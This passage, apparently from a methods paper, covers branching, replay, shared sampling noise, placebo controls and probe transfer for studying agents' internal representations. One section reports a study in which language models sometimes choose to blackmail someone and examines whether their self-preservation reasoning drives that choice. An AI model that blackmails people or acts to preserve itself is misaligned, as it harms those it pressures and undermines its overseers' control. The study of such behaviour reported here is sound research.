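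Klein and colleagues give each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers. At every time step, the program moves each sequence to a starting point that depends only on the step number, and each simulated person always uses the same position in the list of draws. An extra event in one run therefore can't shift the draws for anything else. For some applications, the method reduced the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold. A game can use the same method, with separate sequences for the opponent's moves, the items that appear, and the agent's own choices.

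Even with better bookkeeping, the branches can still diverge into different states. If the agent is in the left arm of the maze in one branch and the right arm in the other, a draw that sends the opponent left blocks the agent in only the first branch. The correlation fades, and sharing random numbers becomes no better than using independent ones. If the same draw regularly helps one branch and hurts the other, the covariance is negative and sharing makes the estimate worse.

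Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, found the same pattern when they compared different language models using shared sampling noise. On computer-science questions, sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed to compare two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones. Branches should therefore benefit most from shared noise just after the root, while they are still nearly identical.

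### The same sampling noise in a language model

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a sampler picks one at random. The Gumbel-max construction separates that choice into a fixed calculation and some noise. For each token $v$, the sampler draws $u_v = -\ln(-\ln r_v)$, where $r_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and then picks

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v\,(\ln p_v + u_v)$$

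This selects each token with exactly the probability $p_v$. A researcher who keeps the values $u_v$ can apply the same noise to different probabilities.

Suppose an agent gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, and the noise is 0.2 for "left" and 0.5 for "right". Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives scores of $-0.31$ and $-0.42$, so the agent picks "left". If a changed history makes the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the same noise gives scores of $-0.16$ and $-0.70$, and the agent still picks "left". With fresh noise, it would have picked "right" 30% of the time. If the changed history instead makes the options equally likely, the same noise gives scores of $-0.49$ and $-0.19$, and the choice switches to "right".

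The example shows counterfactual stability, which means the choice can switch to another token only if that token has gained probability relative to the original one. Reusing the noise therefore gives a counterfactual continuation, which estimates how this run would have gone with a different action. Drawing new noise gives an interventional continuation, which is one example of what the agent might do after that action.

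In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) compared regenerating text with fresh noise and with the original noise. They had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for longer but still reached a different ending. They also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, once in the first half of each answer and once in the second. In both models they tested, the regenerated text was closer to the original when they reused the noise.

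Restarting the sampler with the same seed partway through a sequence assigns the noise to the wrong tokens. If the researcher changes the seventh token and regenerates from the eighth, the eighth token gets the draw that belonged to the first. Chatzi and colleagues save the generator's internal state at every token, which takes far less space than saving a noise value for every word in the vocabulary. However, they replaced one token with another, and a forced command may be longer or shorter than the original. The researcher can number the draws by turn and by position within the turn, so that the next turn begins with matching noise even if the lengths differ.

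If nobody saved the noise, researchers can still estimate it afterwards. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first draws a score for the token the model wrote. It then draws lower scores for the other tokens and subtracts each token's original score to recover the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so each attempt gives one possible counterfactual. The method needs the model's probabilities, so it doesn't work with services that return only text.

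Reusing the same noise does not guarantee a similar run. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, explain that as the new path moves away from the original run, that run may stop influencing it, and the counterfactual then becomes an ordinary interventional outcome.

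A deeper problem is that a model's probabilities don't determine its counterfactuals. Two samplers can match in how often they produce each token and still imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example with three possible outcomes, where the run ended in the second. For a different starting state, the Gumbel-max construction then makes the third outcome more likely and the first less likely than their ordinary probabilities, although the observed outcome seems to give no reason to favor either. A claim about what this agent would have done therefore depends partly on the chosen sampler.

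Sharing noise between branches can change statements about pairs but not average effects, because it changes only how the researcher pairs the runs. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time after its original action and 50% after a forced one, and a single draw decides each outcome. Corvelo Benz and colleagues derive the results for this kind of case. With shared noise, the forced action does better in 10% of pairs and never does worse. With independent noise, it does better in 30% and worse in 20%. The average gain is 10 points both times, but the claim that the forced action never hurt is true only with shared noise. The average distance between the activations of paired branches also depends on the pairing, so a paper that reports such a distance should state how the noise was drawn.

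### Why a repaired run proves little

If a researcher changes one action in a failed run and the agent then succeeds, the original action may not have caused the failure, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 536 failed web tasks from the beginning without giving the agents any information about the failure. Within three attempts, 6.90% of the tasks succeeded. They also reran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 39 of these failed at least once, although the sampling temperature was zero throughout.

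One of the repairs was spurious. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the web pages the agents retrieved lacked the data. On a rerun, the agents answered 30% based on general weather patterns, and the automatic check accepted the answer.

Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded model outputs and tool results up to a chosen step. It stops if any request differs from the record. When they resumed from the step where the failure began, the same failure recurred in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for full reruns. The gain was larger when SymTrace could reuse more of the run, but 71% of the cases had only two or three recorded steps before the failure.

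Fixing the past leaves the future random, so a repaired branch still needs a placebo branch for comparison.

### The placebo in ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds a scoring method around this comparison. Its agents work in a simulated back office, where they read documents, issue refunds and send emails. The simulation is deterministic, so the software returns to a step by restarting and repeating the recorded actions. Before it changes anything, it checks that every observation matches the recording byte for byte. This confirms that the replay reproduces what the agent saw, but the check doesn't compare activations.

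The software then executes a replacement action $a'$ at step $t$, adds the result to the agent's context, and lets the same agent finish the task. It does this five times, and five more times with the original action $a_t$. If $s_f$ of the $k=5$ continuations succeed after the replacement and $s_0$ of the other five succeed after the original action, the score is

$$\frac{s_f - s_0}{k}$$

Any effect of restarting the agent is present in both counts and cancels on average, as does the agent's own tendency to recover.

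The placebo has to branch at the same step as the replacement. In one failed run, the agent issued its last refund at step 42 and sent an incomplete email at step 43. Correcting the email at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo, a score of +80 points. Replacing the refund at step 42 led to no successes, while the placebo there succeeded three times, a score of −60. The placebo at step 42 probably succeeded more often because it lets the agent write a better email, whereas the one at step 43 sends the incomplete email again.

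The placebo also needs fresh noise. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) proves that, under the Gumbel-max construction, the original state and action lead back to the observed outcome with probability 1. A placebo that reuses the original noise therefore repeats the original run. This is a good identity check, but it can't show how often the agent would have recovered. To measure that, a researcher can draw new noise for each continuation and use it in both the forced branch and its placebo. Sharing the noise keeps the comparison fair and reduces the variance.

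Canale and Soulis tested their scoring with an intervention that does nothing, replaying the agent's own action at a random step in each failed run. The continuations succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a control, this would look like a useful repair, but after subtracting the placebo, the score was −0.6 points. Every branching experiment can include this test, and a score far from zero would point to a fault in the software or the analysis.

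They also filtered the runs before scoring them. For each of 143 candidates, they replayed the original action five times at the first step where the agent was about to do something irreversible. They kept failed runs whose replays succeeded at most once and successful runs whose replays succeeded at least four times. This left 62 failures and 41 successes, 103 runs in total. Their results therefore apply to runs with fairly predictable outcomes.

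Five replays make a rough filter. An agent that recovers 40% of the time has a 34% chance of recovering at most once in five replays, so some unstable runs will pass. Those that pass will also tend to look more stable than they are, so the researcher should never reuse the filtering replays as the placebo when computing the score.

### How precise five continuations are

If the true success rates are $p_f$ after the forced action and $p_0$ after the original one, the standard error of the score for one item is

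$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_f(1-p_f)}{k} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{k}}$$

The standard error is largest when both rates are one half. With $k=5$, each rate then contributes 0.05 to the variance, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1} = 0.32$, or 32 percentage points. A single item's score of +40 could easily be chance. Even five failures in five are weak evidence that an agent can't recover, because an agent with a 45% success rate fails five times in a row about 5% of the time.

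Averaging over the 62 failures reduces this part of the error to at most $0.316/\sqrt{62} = 0.04$, or 4 points. The full uncertainty is larger because some failures are easier to repair than others. If the true effects vary across roots with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $v$ is the variance of the difference for one continuation per arm, then with $n$ roots

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{v}{k}\right)$$

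Take $\sigma = 0.3$ and the largest value for independent continuations, $v = 0.5$. A budget of 620 continuations then gives the following standard errors:

| Roots | Continuations per arm | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 10 | 6.7 points |
| 62 | 5 | 5.5 points |
| 310 | 1 | 4.4 points |

If the aim is to estimate an average effect and new roots are easy to collect, adding roots is better than adding continuations. Canale and Soulis found that the number of continuations was not their main limitation. When they recomputed the scores with one continuation per arm instead of five, the scores changed by only 3.2 points on average. To learn what happens at a particular step, though, a researcher has to run many continuations from that step.

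### Resampling a model's reasoning

Several recent studies use branching to measure how much one sentence of a model's written reasoning affects its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which models sometimes choose to blackmail someone. For each of four models, they took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. They then compared outcomes when the model kept the sentence with outcomes when it wrote something different in its place.

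A model often repeats a deleted idea a few sentences later, which hides the idea's effect. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted how many attempts this took. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that laid out a plan had larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation statements don't meaningfully drive the blackmail.

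The measure that counts only continuations in which a removed idea never returns selects them by something that happens after the branch. In those continuations, the model may have already decided against blackmail for another reason, so some of the apparent effect of removing the idea could come from the selection. The simpler comparison avoids this problem by including continuations whether or not the idea returns, but it measures only the effect of removing the sentence once.

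Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had little effect on the outcome. Sentences that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. This fits the evidence that models process unexpected text differently, and is another reason to resample a model until it takes the desired action by itself. Every attempt starts from the same prefix, so choosing among them does not select for a different hidden memory. However, the chosen sentence may still contain more than the intended idea.

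For a question about job applications, they spread the samples differently, generating 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé and resampling only once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged within each group. A single continuation gives almost no information about one sentence's effect, but the average can show that calling a candidate overqualified usually makes an interview less likely.

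Other studies look for the exact token at which an outcome changes. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens after which GPT-3.5 suddenly became confident of an answer. But with few samples, chance produces similar jumps. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that as the number of samples grows, the outcome probabilities become smooth almost everywhere, with sudden changes at only a few key positions. If an outcome has a true probability of one half and the researcher draws 20 continuations at each position, the estimated difference between two neighbouring positions has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Among 100 neighbouring pairs with no real change, about five would still differ by more than 31 percentage points.

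A method that needs less compute leaves out the continuation. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly changes the numbers in a reasoning step and then makes the model answer immediately. In a branch, the model continues reasoning and can correct the changed numbers, so a step can affect the immediate answer without affecting the branch's final answer.

### Counting roots instead of branches

Ten branches from one root are not ten independent runs. They share a maze, a cue and a memory, so if one succeeds, the others probably will too. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between outcomes from the same root and $m$ the number of branches per root. When the researcher estimates an overall average, the effective number of runs is

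$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 62 roots, ten branches each and a correlation of 0.5 between branches of the same root, the 620 branches give about as much information as 113 independent runs. Treating them as 620 independent runs would give a standard error less than half the correct size. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole roots. The researcher draws 62 roots at random with replacement, keeps all the branches of each one, recomputes the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Canale and Soulis similarly resample whole items.

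Comparing branches from the same root removes whatever that root contributes equally to both arms, a major advantage of branching. But the effect of the forced action still varies between roots, so each root counts as one observation in the final average.

Branches from the same root also need to stay together when the data are split to train and test a probe. Suppose a researcher makes 50 branches from each of 20 corridor runs, and the walls have a different texture in every run. If the researcher splits the branches at random, every texture appears in both the training and the test data. A probe can then learn which texture went with which cue and score 100%, even if the agent has forgotten the cue. Splitting by root puts only unfamiliar textures in the test set, so the score falls to about 50% if the agent has forgotten the cue.

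A group may need to include more than one root. Two roots from steps 10 and 15 of the same run share most of their history, so they belong on the same side of the split. For language-model agents, it is often safer to keep all runs of the same task together, because a probe can learn to recognise the task.

### How the choice of branch points biases results

Researchers who measure the effect at 20 steps, select the step with the largest measured effect and report that same measurement will overestimate the effect. If each measurement has a standard error of 32 points and no step has a true effect, the largest of 20 independent measurements averages about +60 points. Measuring the effect again with fresh continuations from the selected step removes this bias, although the result still describes an unusual step.

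Small shifts in the branch point can also affect the result. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning around the step where the model commits to an answer, and repeats most of its tests with the cut on the other side of that step. Cutting just before the step removes the commitment, but the model can often work out the same answer again from what remains, while cutting just after it removes only the text that follows. Using only one of these cuts could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the commitment mattered.

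The paper also compares its chosen cuts with cuts at uniformly random steps, which is a useful control for any branching study. Macar and colleagues used a similar control. They inserted their sentences at the five positions where earlier resampling had found the largest effects, then at random positions, and got similar results. If the random positions had shown no effect, the effect would have been specific to the selected positions and not general to the agent's behaviour.

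## Choosing a design and diagnosing a lost encoding

Branching gives a researcher the most control over the loop, but many questions don't need it. The table compares the designs. It separates replay of the agent's own log from replay of anyone else's because the two differ so much in faithfulness.

| Design | Faithfulness to free behaviour | Cost | Engineering effort | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
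| Free-running recording | Complete, including any confounds | One network pass and one environment step per step | Low | What do the activations contain when the agent acts normally? |
| Fixed replay, own complete log | Same activations, apart from rounding | Network passes only | Low if the log is complete | What was in the layers that nobody saved? Does the encoding need the starting memory or the previous-action input? |
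| Fixed replay, another log | Lower the more unusual the log is for this agent | Network passes only | Low | How do several agents or checkpoints respond to identical inputs? |
| Action clamping | The world responds correctly, but the agent may find the actions strange | Network passes and environment steps | Moderate, mostly in feeding back the right action | Does the encoding survive when the route no longer depends on it? |
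| State restoration | As good as a free run if the world and memory match | Snapshots and restores, plus the run that follows | Low for a gridworld, high for a whole computer | Does the agent's memory or the world carry the information? |
| Branching | Complete up to the changed factor | Everything above, times the number of branches | Highest | What does one action do to later activations? |

Almost every study should include a replay of the agent's own log, because it takes few resources and a mismatch exposes a fault in the log or the code. Beyond that, the best choice is usually the design that answers the question with the fewest resources.

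### A simple cost model

Let $N$ be the number of network passes, $E$ the number of environment steps and $R$ the number of restores, and let each $c$ be the time that one of them takes. Then

$$\text{time} = N c_{\text{net}} + E c_{\text{env}} + R c_{\text{restore}}$$
$$\text{storage} = (\text{numbers recorded}) \times (\text{bytes per number}) + (\text{snapshots}) \times (\text{snapshot size})$$

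A free or clamped run of $T$ steps has $N = E = T$. A fixed replay has $N = T$ and $E = 0$. Branching from $K$ roots, with $m$ continuations per root and an average of $L$ steps per continuation, has $N = E = KmL$ and $R = Km$.

Re-execution replaces each restore with extra environment steps. Getting back to step $t$ takes $t-1$ steps, so returning once to every step of a 1,000-step run takes

$$0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + 999 = \frac{999 \times 1{,}000}{2} = 499{,}500$$

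environment steps. The alternative is to save 1,000 snapshots during the original run and load each one. A compromise is to save every hundredth step and re-execute from the nearest earlier snapshot, which needs ten snapshots and 49,500 steps.

The next table applies the model to three agents. The speeds are round numbers chosen for illustration. The branching experiment has ten roots and ten continuations per root, and each continuation is half as long as the original run.

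| | Gridworld agent | 3D navigation agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 50 turns |
| Network time per step or turn | 0.2 ms | 5 ms | 10 s |
| Environment time per step or turn | 0.1 ms | 10 ms | 10 s |
| Time to restore the world | 0.1 ms | 50 ms | 1 s |
| Returning the world to every step by re-execution | 50 s | 83 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Returning the world to every step from snapshots | 0.1 s | 50 s | 50 s |
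| Running 100 branches | 15 s | 12.5 minutes | 14 hours |

The gridworld agent in this example is modeled on the foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which have 512 memory units and move on a grid of 96 by 96 squares. At four bytes per number, a 1,000-step recording of the memory takes 2 megabytes. If each square takes four bytes, a snapshot of the grid takes about 37 kilobytes, and 1,000 snapshots take 37 megabytes. Every design is practical at this size, so the researcher can choose based only on the research question. Re-execution is also fast enough to serve as an independent check on the snapshots.

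For the 3D navigation agent, drawing the camera image takes most of the environment's time. If the researcher has saved the agent's memory, re-execution can skip the drawing until the branch point, because the network doesn't need to process the earlier images. Images also take up most of the storage. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 197 kilobytes, so a fixed-replay log of 1,000 steps takes 197 megabytes, compared with 12 megabytes for saving a recurrent memory of 3,072 numbers at each step. Clamping requires only the stored actions, but it has to redraw every image.

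Suppose each turn of the coding agent adds 1,000 tokens, half written by the model and half by its tools. Over 50 turns, the model writes 25,000 tokens, which takes 500 seconds at 50 tokens per second. A replay is much faster because a transformer can process a finished text all at once. At 5,000 tokens per second, the whole 50,000-token log takes ten seconds. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) makes its recordings this way. It first generates an answer, then runs the prompt and answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the same hidden states as generation did.

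Branches don't get this speed-up, because the model has to write each continuation token by token and its commands have to run. In the example, the 100 branches take about 14 hours one after another, while restoring the computer and re-encoding the conversation 100 times takes ten minutes, so a faster snapshot system would save almost no time. Running the branches in parallel, or stopping each one once the needed data has been recorded, would save much more.

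Activations can also take up a lot of disk space. A model the size of Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers of 8,192 numbers, so at two bytes per number, recording every layer at every token of the log takes 66 gigabytes. Recording only the last token before each command takes 66 megabytes. An intermediate option is to store one layer at every generated token, as *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) does, using a 16-bit format and converting to 32 bits for the analysis.

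### Is the encoding gone, or has it moved?

If a probe reads the cue well from free-running activations but fails on a replay, the researcher should check whether the information is really missing before looking for the cause. The network may still carry it in a different direction of activation space, which the probe doesn't measure.

The check is to train one probe in each condition and test both probes in both conditions. The results on the replay data separate most of the possibilities:

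| Probe from free runs, tested on replay | Probe from replay, tested on replay | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The encoding is where it was |
| About chance | High | It has moved |
| Well below chance | High | It has reversed |
| About chance | About chance | It is gone, or this kind of probe can no longer read it |
| High | About chance | There was too little replay data to train the second probe |

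Both probes need equal amounts of training data, with all branches of a root on the same side of the split.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives the geometry behind this. Let $u_F$ be the vector from the average right-cue activation to the average left-cue activation in free runs, and $u_R$ the same vector in the replay. A simple probe from free runs measures how far activations lie along $u_F$. In the replay, it therefore finds the two cues separated by $\alpha \lVert u_R \rVert$, where

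$$\alpha = \frac{u_F \cdot u_R}{\lVert u_F \rVert \, \lVert u_R \rVert}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the direction is the same in both conditions. At 0 the old probe performs at chance, and at negative values it scores below chance because it tends to reverse the answers. If the activations vary around their averages with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and the cues are equally common, the old probe's accuracy is $\Phi(\alpha \lVert u_R \rVert / 2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\lVert u_R \rVert = 4\sigma$, the old probe scores 84% at $\alpha = 0.5$, 50% at $\alpha = 0$ and 16% at $\alpha = -0.5$. A new probe scores 98% in all three cases, because the replay contains equally clear information in each.

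This calculation assumes the researcher has subtracted each condition's average activation. Without that step, a shift that affects both cues equally can push every activation to one side of the old probe's threshold. The probe then predicts the same cue every time and scores 50%, even if $\alpha$ is 1. Subtracting the averages is easy, so it is worth trying first.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found reversals in Google's Gemma 3. They trained a probe to tell true from false answers to yes/no questions, then measured the margin

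$$\sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the false one. After a few exchanges in which the model played along with "opposite day", the margin turned negative, so false answers looked truer to the probe than true ones. They then trained a probe that also worked on opposite day. In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, that probe kept working on general science questions but reversed on questions about the topic. The model had reorganised the information, and a researcher who saw only "the probe fails" could have concluded that it had forgotten the facts.

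*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a clear example of each outcome, although both came from further training and not from replay. In one case, a training objective made activations more like their own reconstructions, and both old and newly trained probes then failed, so the information was gone. In the other, old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of ordinary training. Fitting an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) from the new activations to the old ones restored the old probes in all nine cases, so the information had only moved. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost probe performance.

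The same method suits replay experiments well because matched pairs are easy to collect. The researcher pairs activations from the same step of the same run in both conditions, fits the map without using the cue, and tests the old probe on mapped activations from other runs. Even if the map fails, a new probe may succeed, for example when there were too few pairs to fit a large matrix.

Failed transfer is weak evidence by itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes with fixed weights scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on new text with numbered sentences, and between 11.1% and 12.2% on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers had also shortened the text and moved every token, and the paper warns that such a failure doesn't show that the information is absent. It is also possible to read too much into failed transfer when there was little to transfer.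 *Intention Collapse* (2026) takes worse transfer between two ways of prompting as a sign that the representation has shifted. But for one of its models, Mistral-7B, probes trained and tested in the same condition reached an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.56, and all three confidence intervals included chance. (AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a positive example above a negative one.)

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech* (2026) explains this for human brain recordings by treating imagined speech as planning, mimed speech as planning plus movement, and vocalized speech as both plus the sound of one's own voice. A decoder trained on vocalized speech can rely on sound, which is missing when the person only imagines speaking. A decoder trained on imagined speech can use only the planning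 signal, so the extra signals in vocalized speech disturb it only where they overlap with that signal.

In agent recordings, free runs are usually the richer condition, since they may contain signals from the agent's chosen route. If a probe trained on replays works on free runs but a probe trained on free runs fails on replays, the encoding probably survives and the second probe relied on signals that replays lack. But training on the poorer condition doesn't always transfer better. In *Computational assessment of visual coding across mouse brain areas and behavioural states*, decoders trained to identify what a mouse was seeing lost accuracy whenever the mouse's running speed differed between training and testing. They lost more when trained on slow running and tested on fast running than the other way round, probably because they couldn't learn from the slow data how fast running changes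 the activity.

### A diagnostic sequence

If new probes also fail on the replay, the next step is to find out which difference from the free run removed the encoding. The researcher starts from a replay that should work and changes one thing at a time:

1. *Replay the agent's own complete log from its true starting memory.* The encoding should be as strong as in the free run. If it isn't, the log is missing an input, the weights are from another checkpoint, or the network's internal noise has changed. The later tests mean little until this one passes.
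2. *Reset only the memory.* In the corridor, this means giving the agent a blank memory after it has seen the cue and then continuing with its own log. A loss means that the encoding depended on something stored before the reset.
3. *Remove only the previous-action input.* A loss means that the network was working the variable out from its own moves.
4. *Clamp another agent's actions.* The memory and the previous-action input are now correct for the route taken. A loss means that the encoding depended on the agent's own route, or that the new route led somewhere the agent can't handle.
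5. *Change only the world.* The agent follows its own logged actions, but the researcher hides or alters one thing that it can see. A loss means that the encoding came from that part of the view.

Filling the previous-action input with zeros in test 3 may make the network respond as though a new episode had begun, because many agents receive zeros there at the start of an episode. Randomly swapping the logged actions between left-cue and right-cue runs is safer, because the network still receives familiar values but their sequence no longer reveals the cue. For a language-model agent, the equivalent is to replace its past commands in the context with neutral ones of the same length and leave the tool results unchanged.

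Here is the sequence in the wide corridor, where agents drift towards the cued side. The probe reads the cue at step 10. Three imaginary agents behave identically when they choose their own actions but carry the cue in different ways: the first remembers it, the second has no memory but sees which wall is nearer, and the third can't see the walls but counts its sideways steps. The original, failed replay used the log of an agent that walks straight down the middle. The replay began after the cue, with a blank memory and zeros for the previous action. The accuracies are invented for illustration and assume a new probe is trained in each condition.

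| Condition | Remembers the cue | Sees the nearer wall | Counts its own steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free run | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Original, failed replay | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1. Own log, true starting memory | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 2. Memory reset after the cue | 62% | 98% | 95% |
| 3. Previous actions swapped between runs | 97% | 98% | 50% |
| 4. Clamped to the middle of the corridor | 94% | 50% | 50% |
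| 5. Own actions, side walls hidden | 96% | 50% | 98% |

The free run and the failed replay don't distinguish these agents, but each agent has a different pattern of results across the five tests. The first agent depends mainly on its memory. It still scores 62% after the reset because its log shows it drifting and its activations also reflect the view. The second agent fails only when its view stops revealing the cue. The third fails when its record of its own moves no longer matches the cue, either because the researcher swapped that record or because the forced route had no sideways steps.

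With 200 test runs, an accuracy near 98% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and one near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. The drop from 98% to 97% in the first column is therefore within the noise, but the drop to 62% is too large to be noise.

An agent can also pass all five tests and still fail the original replay. This happens when it has two sources for the same information, such as memory and the view, and either one is enough, so removing one at a time never causes a loss. The researcher can then start from the failed replay and restore one thing at a time. If restoring the memory brings the encoding back, and so does restoring the agent's own route, then each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

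A drop in Test 4 could mean either that the probe was reading the route or that an unfamiliar route disrupted a real memory. Using the agent's own routes reduces this ambiguity. For each run, the researcher shows a cue, then flips a coin to decide whether to clamp the agent to a route from its left-cue runs or one from its right-cue runs. The agent knows both routes well, and because the choice is random, neither predicts the cue.

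### When the probe reads behaviour

The coin flip also resolves the main objection to trusting free-running results, which is that a probe may be decoding traces of the agent's behaviour. If it is, the free-running score is inflated, and the "lost" encoding may never have existed in the form the researcher assumed.

*Bad Habits* (2023) calls this problem policy confounding. One example is a T-maze on ice, where a signal at the start determines which end of the maze has the reward. If the agent moves at random, predicting the reward at step 8 requires both the signal and the agent's location. Under the best policy, the location is enough, because the agent's first action depends on the signal and all its later locations depend on that action. An agent trained on its own good behaviour can therefore learn to ignore the signal once it has started moving, and a probe trained on the same behaviour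 can learn to use the location instead of the signal.

Some numbers show how clamping breaks the link. Suppose that in 1,000 free runs, half with each cue, the agent ends up on the cued side 90% of the time:

| | Free runs: left side | Free runs: right side | Clamped by coin flip: left side | Clamped by coin flip: right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cue | 450 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Right cue | 50 | 450 | 250 | 250 |

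A probe that reads only the agent's position scores 90% on the free runs. On the clamped runs it scores 50%, because $P(\text{left cue} \mid \text{left side})$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. More generally, the best possible score from the route alone is the average of $\max_c P(c \mid \text{route})$ over routes. If a coin chooses the route, this is the accuracy of always guessing the more common cue. Any accuracy above that must come from the agent's memory of the cue.

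Clamping can make the score too low, because an agent that treats forced steps as evidence may lose a memory that was sound until then. The free-running score may instead be too high, so reporting both gives a better picture than choosing one. If the two scores are close, neither problem is serious.

Neuroscientists can't clamp a mouse's actions so easily, so they usually correct for behaviour in the analysis. *Amplitude modulations of cortical sensory responses in pulsatile evidence accumulation* studied mice steering through a virtual maze. The mice turned by changing their view angle, so the angle was related to their coming choice. When the researchers replaced six task variables with the closest set of uncorrelated ones, decoding accuracy fell slightly, but they could still decode view angle, speed, evidence, choice and the previous reward. *Cerebellar involvement in an evidence-accumulation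 decision-making task* separated choice from evidence by shuffling the choices among trials with the same evidence. This made decoding of choice much less accurate, so the neurons carried information about choice beyond what the evidence could explain.

Other studies address movement directly. *Continuous multiplexed population representations of task context* selected data so that mice had the same distribution of running speeds in two tasks, and the task could be identified from neural activity as well as before the selection. *Anterior cingulate neurons combine outcome monitoring of past decisions* modeled each neuron's activity from posture, movement and task variables, and found that movement could not fully explain the signals about earlier trials.

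These corrections also work on logs from artificial agents and need no new runs. But they account only for behaviour that the researcher measured, whereas choosing the route by coin flip removes any link that runs through the agent's movements. Matching also needs runs that break the usual pattern, so it is impossible if the agent always drifts to the cued side. If the agent does so 98% of the time, 1,000 runs will include only about 20 exceptions, and the agent may have misread the cue in those runs.

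Sometimes an agent's own mistakes help distinguish an encoding of how good each action is from an encoding of the coming action. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) trains probes to read how good each available action is from a language-model agent's hidden state just before it acts, and compares that ranking with the agent's policy. When the top-ranked action differs from the one the agent prefers, a probe that merely detected the coming action would get the ranking wrong. The same comparison shows why a real encoding needn't affect behaviour.

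The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues are a harder case. A linear decoder could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past and future from its current memory, judged against a baseline based on how far agents move on average. But an agent that tends to keep walking in one direction, or that sleeps for long stretches (these agents slept about a quarter of the time), has a more predictable future than the average suggests, whether or not it plans. Habits may not be the whole explanation, because the decoding worked only in agents that had received extra training to report their own position and fell to chance in the others. However, the two groups may also have moved differently. Clamping would help with the result for past positions, since a researcher could force routes that don't follow the agent's habits and test whether its memory still tracks them.

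### Studies that compared both kinds of data

Allchin provides the most direct comparison, using the same frozen networks on their own runs and on random play. If a recovery below 0.5 counts as a failure, the probe failed on 106 machines with the agents' own runs and on 112 with random play. The counts are 86 and 96 with a threshold of 0.3, and 116 and 125 with a threshold of 0.7, so the probe failed less often on the agents' own runs at all three thresholds. A more flexible, non-linear probe gave similar results, with 103 failures on the agents' own runs and 109 on random play.

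The inflation varied by task. Where the agent had fully encoded the state but still played badly, the probe read the state equally well from both kinds of data. Probe scores fell most for counters that agents had only partly learned. If this is typical, a near-perfect free-running score is more trustworthy than a middling one. That may not hold when the agent's behaviour reveals the variable outright, as it does in the wide corridor.

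Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained GRU agents in T-mazes and a foggy hill-climbing task, and measured the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief. The belief is the probability that an ideal observer would give to each possible world state after the same history. Mutual information is zero when two quantities are unrelated and grows as one reveals more about the other. The researchers repeated the measurement with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of actions chosen at random. Mutual information increased over training at every level, including when all actions were random.

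So the encoding did not depend on the agent following its own policy. However, these agents had made random moves 20% of the time during training, so they may have been unusually well prepared for them. The heights of the curves are also hard to compare between levels, because random play changes which beliefs occur and therefore how much information there is to find.

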